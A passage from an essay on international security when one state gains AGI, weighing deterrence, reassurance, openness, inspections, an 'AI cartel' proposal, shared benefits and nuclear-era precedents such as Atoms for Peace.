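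Reassurance means making restraint more attractive, through transparency, shared technology or even leaving some AI facilities exposed as a sign of good faith. It is the only one of the three that reduces the hacked state's reason to strike. Mueller warns that reputations change slowly, and that audiences notice whatever fits their suspicions and believe actions over words. A state caught hacking its rival's launch system would therefore have great difficulty reassuring that rival.

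The strategies can conflict, because a data centre cannot be both well protected and exposed enough to reassure a rival. Mueller therefore favours steps that help with one aim without harming another, such as getting better at tracing attacks. He also advises the country leading in AI not to exaggerate AGI's capabilities to an insecure rival. His evidence is that deterrence has usually worked between major powers. This is encouraging, but none of those cases involved one power gaining something like AGI.

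### Whether openness calms a rival

Kreps expects openness to reduce miscalculation, but a government's disclosures can also frighten its rival. In the late 1950s many Americans feared that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. Satellite photographs then showed that the United States was ahead, which calmed the Americans who saw them. In October 1961 the deputy defence secretary, Roswell Gilpatric, publicly announced the American lead. Some historians think this exposure of Soviet weakness helped persuade Khrushchev to put missiles in Cuba the next year.

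Openness about AGI would probably have similarly mixed effects. A demonstration could calm the hacked state's leaders if the AGI is weaker than they fear and they believe they have seen the whole system, but if it is as strong as they fear, the demonstration would remove their remaining doubts about its strength. Letting inspectors confirm the AGI's limits, such as its lack of connection to military networks, would help more. Disclosing where the AGI runs would be riskier, because the rival could use that information to target it.

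In the same collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain why inspections of this kind are difficult. Military and civilian AI look almost identical, and inspectors who examined them closely enough to tell them apart would learn industrial and military secrets. They call this the "dead zone" for arms control. They propose instead an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military AI recognisable through special hardware, watermarks or safety procedures. Companies might join to win government contracts and keep access to markets.

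Vaynman and Volpe assume that the major powers will reach important milestones in AI at nearly the same time. Their proposed cartel is therefore better suited to the years before AGI, or after both sides have it, than to the unequal period in between, when the hacked state is most afraid. During that period, the hacking state would need the bargain less, and special hardware would give no evidence about a secret system that didn't use it.

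The state with AGI could also share what the AGI produces, such as medicines or income. Mueller thinks rewards work best when they continue only as long as the other side behaves well. The hacked state would then gain something each month from not attacking, but it would have to trust a far stronger rival to keep providing the rewards. The hacked state would also be unwise to install software written by an AGI that had just broken into its networks. It could more easily accept money, or medicines that its own scientists could test.

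The nuclear precedents are discouraging. In 1946 the United States offered to put atomic energy under international control and eventually give up its bombs, but the Soviet Union would not accept inspections while the Americans still had bombs. From 1953 the American Atoms for Peace programme shared civilian nuclear technology in return for promises of peaceful use. In 1974 India tested a nuclear explosive made with plutonium from a reactor. Canada had supplied the reactor and the United States had supplied heavy water for it, both for peaceful purposes.
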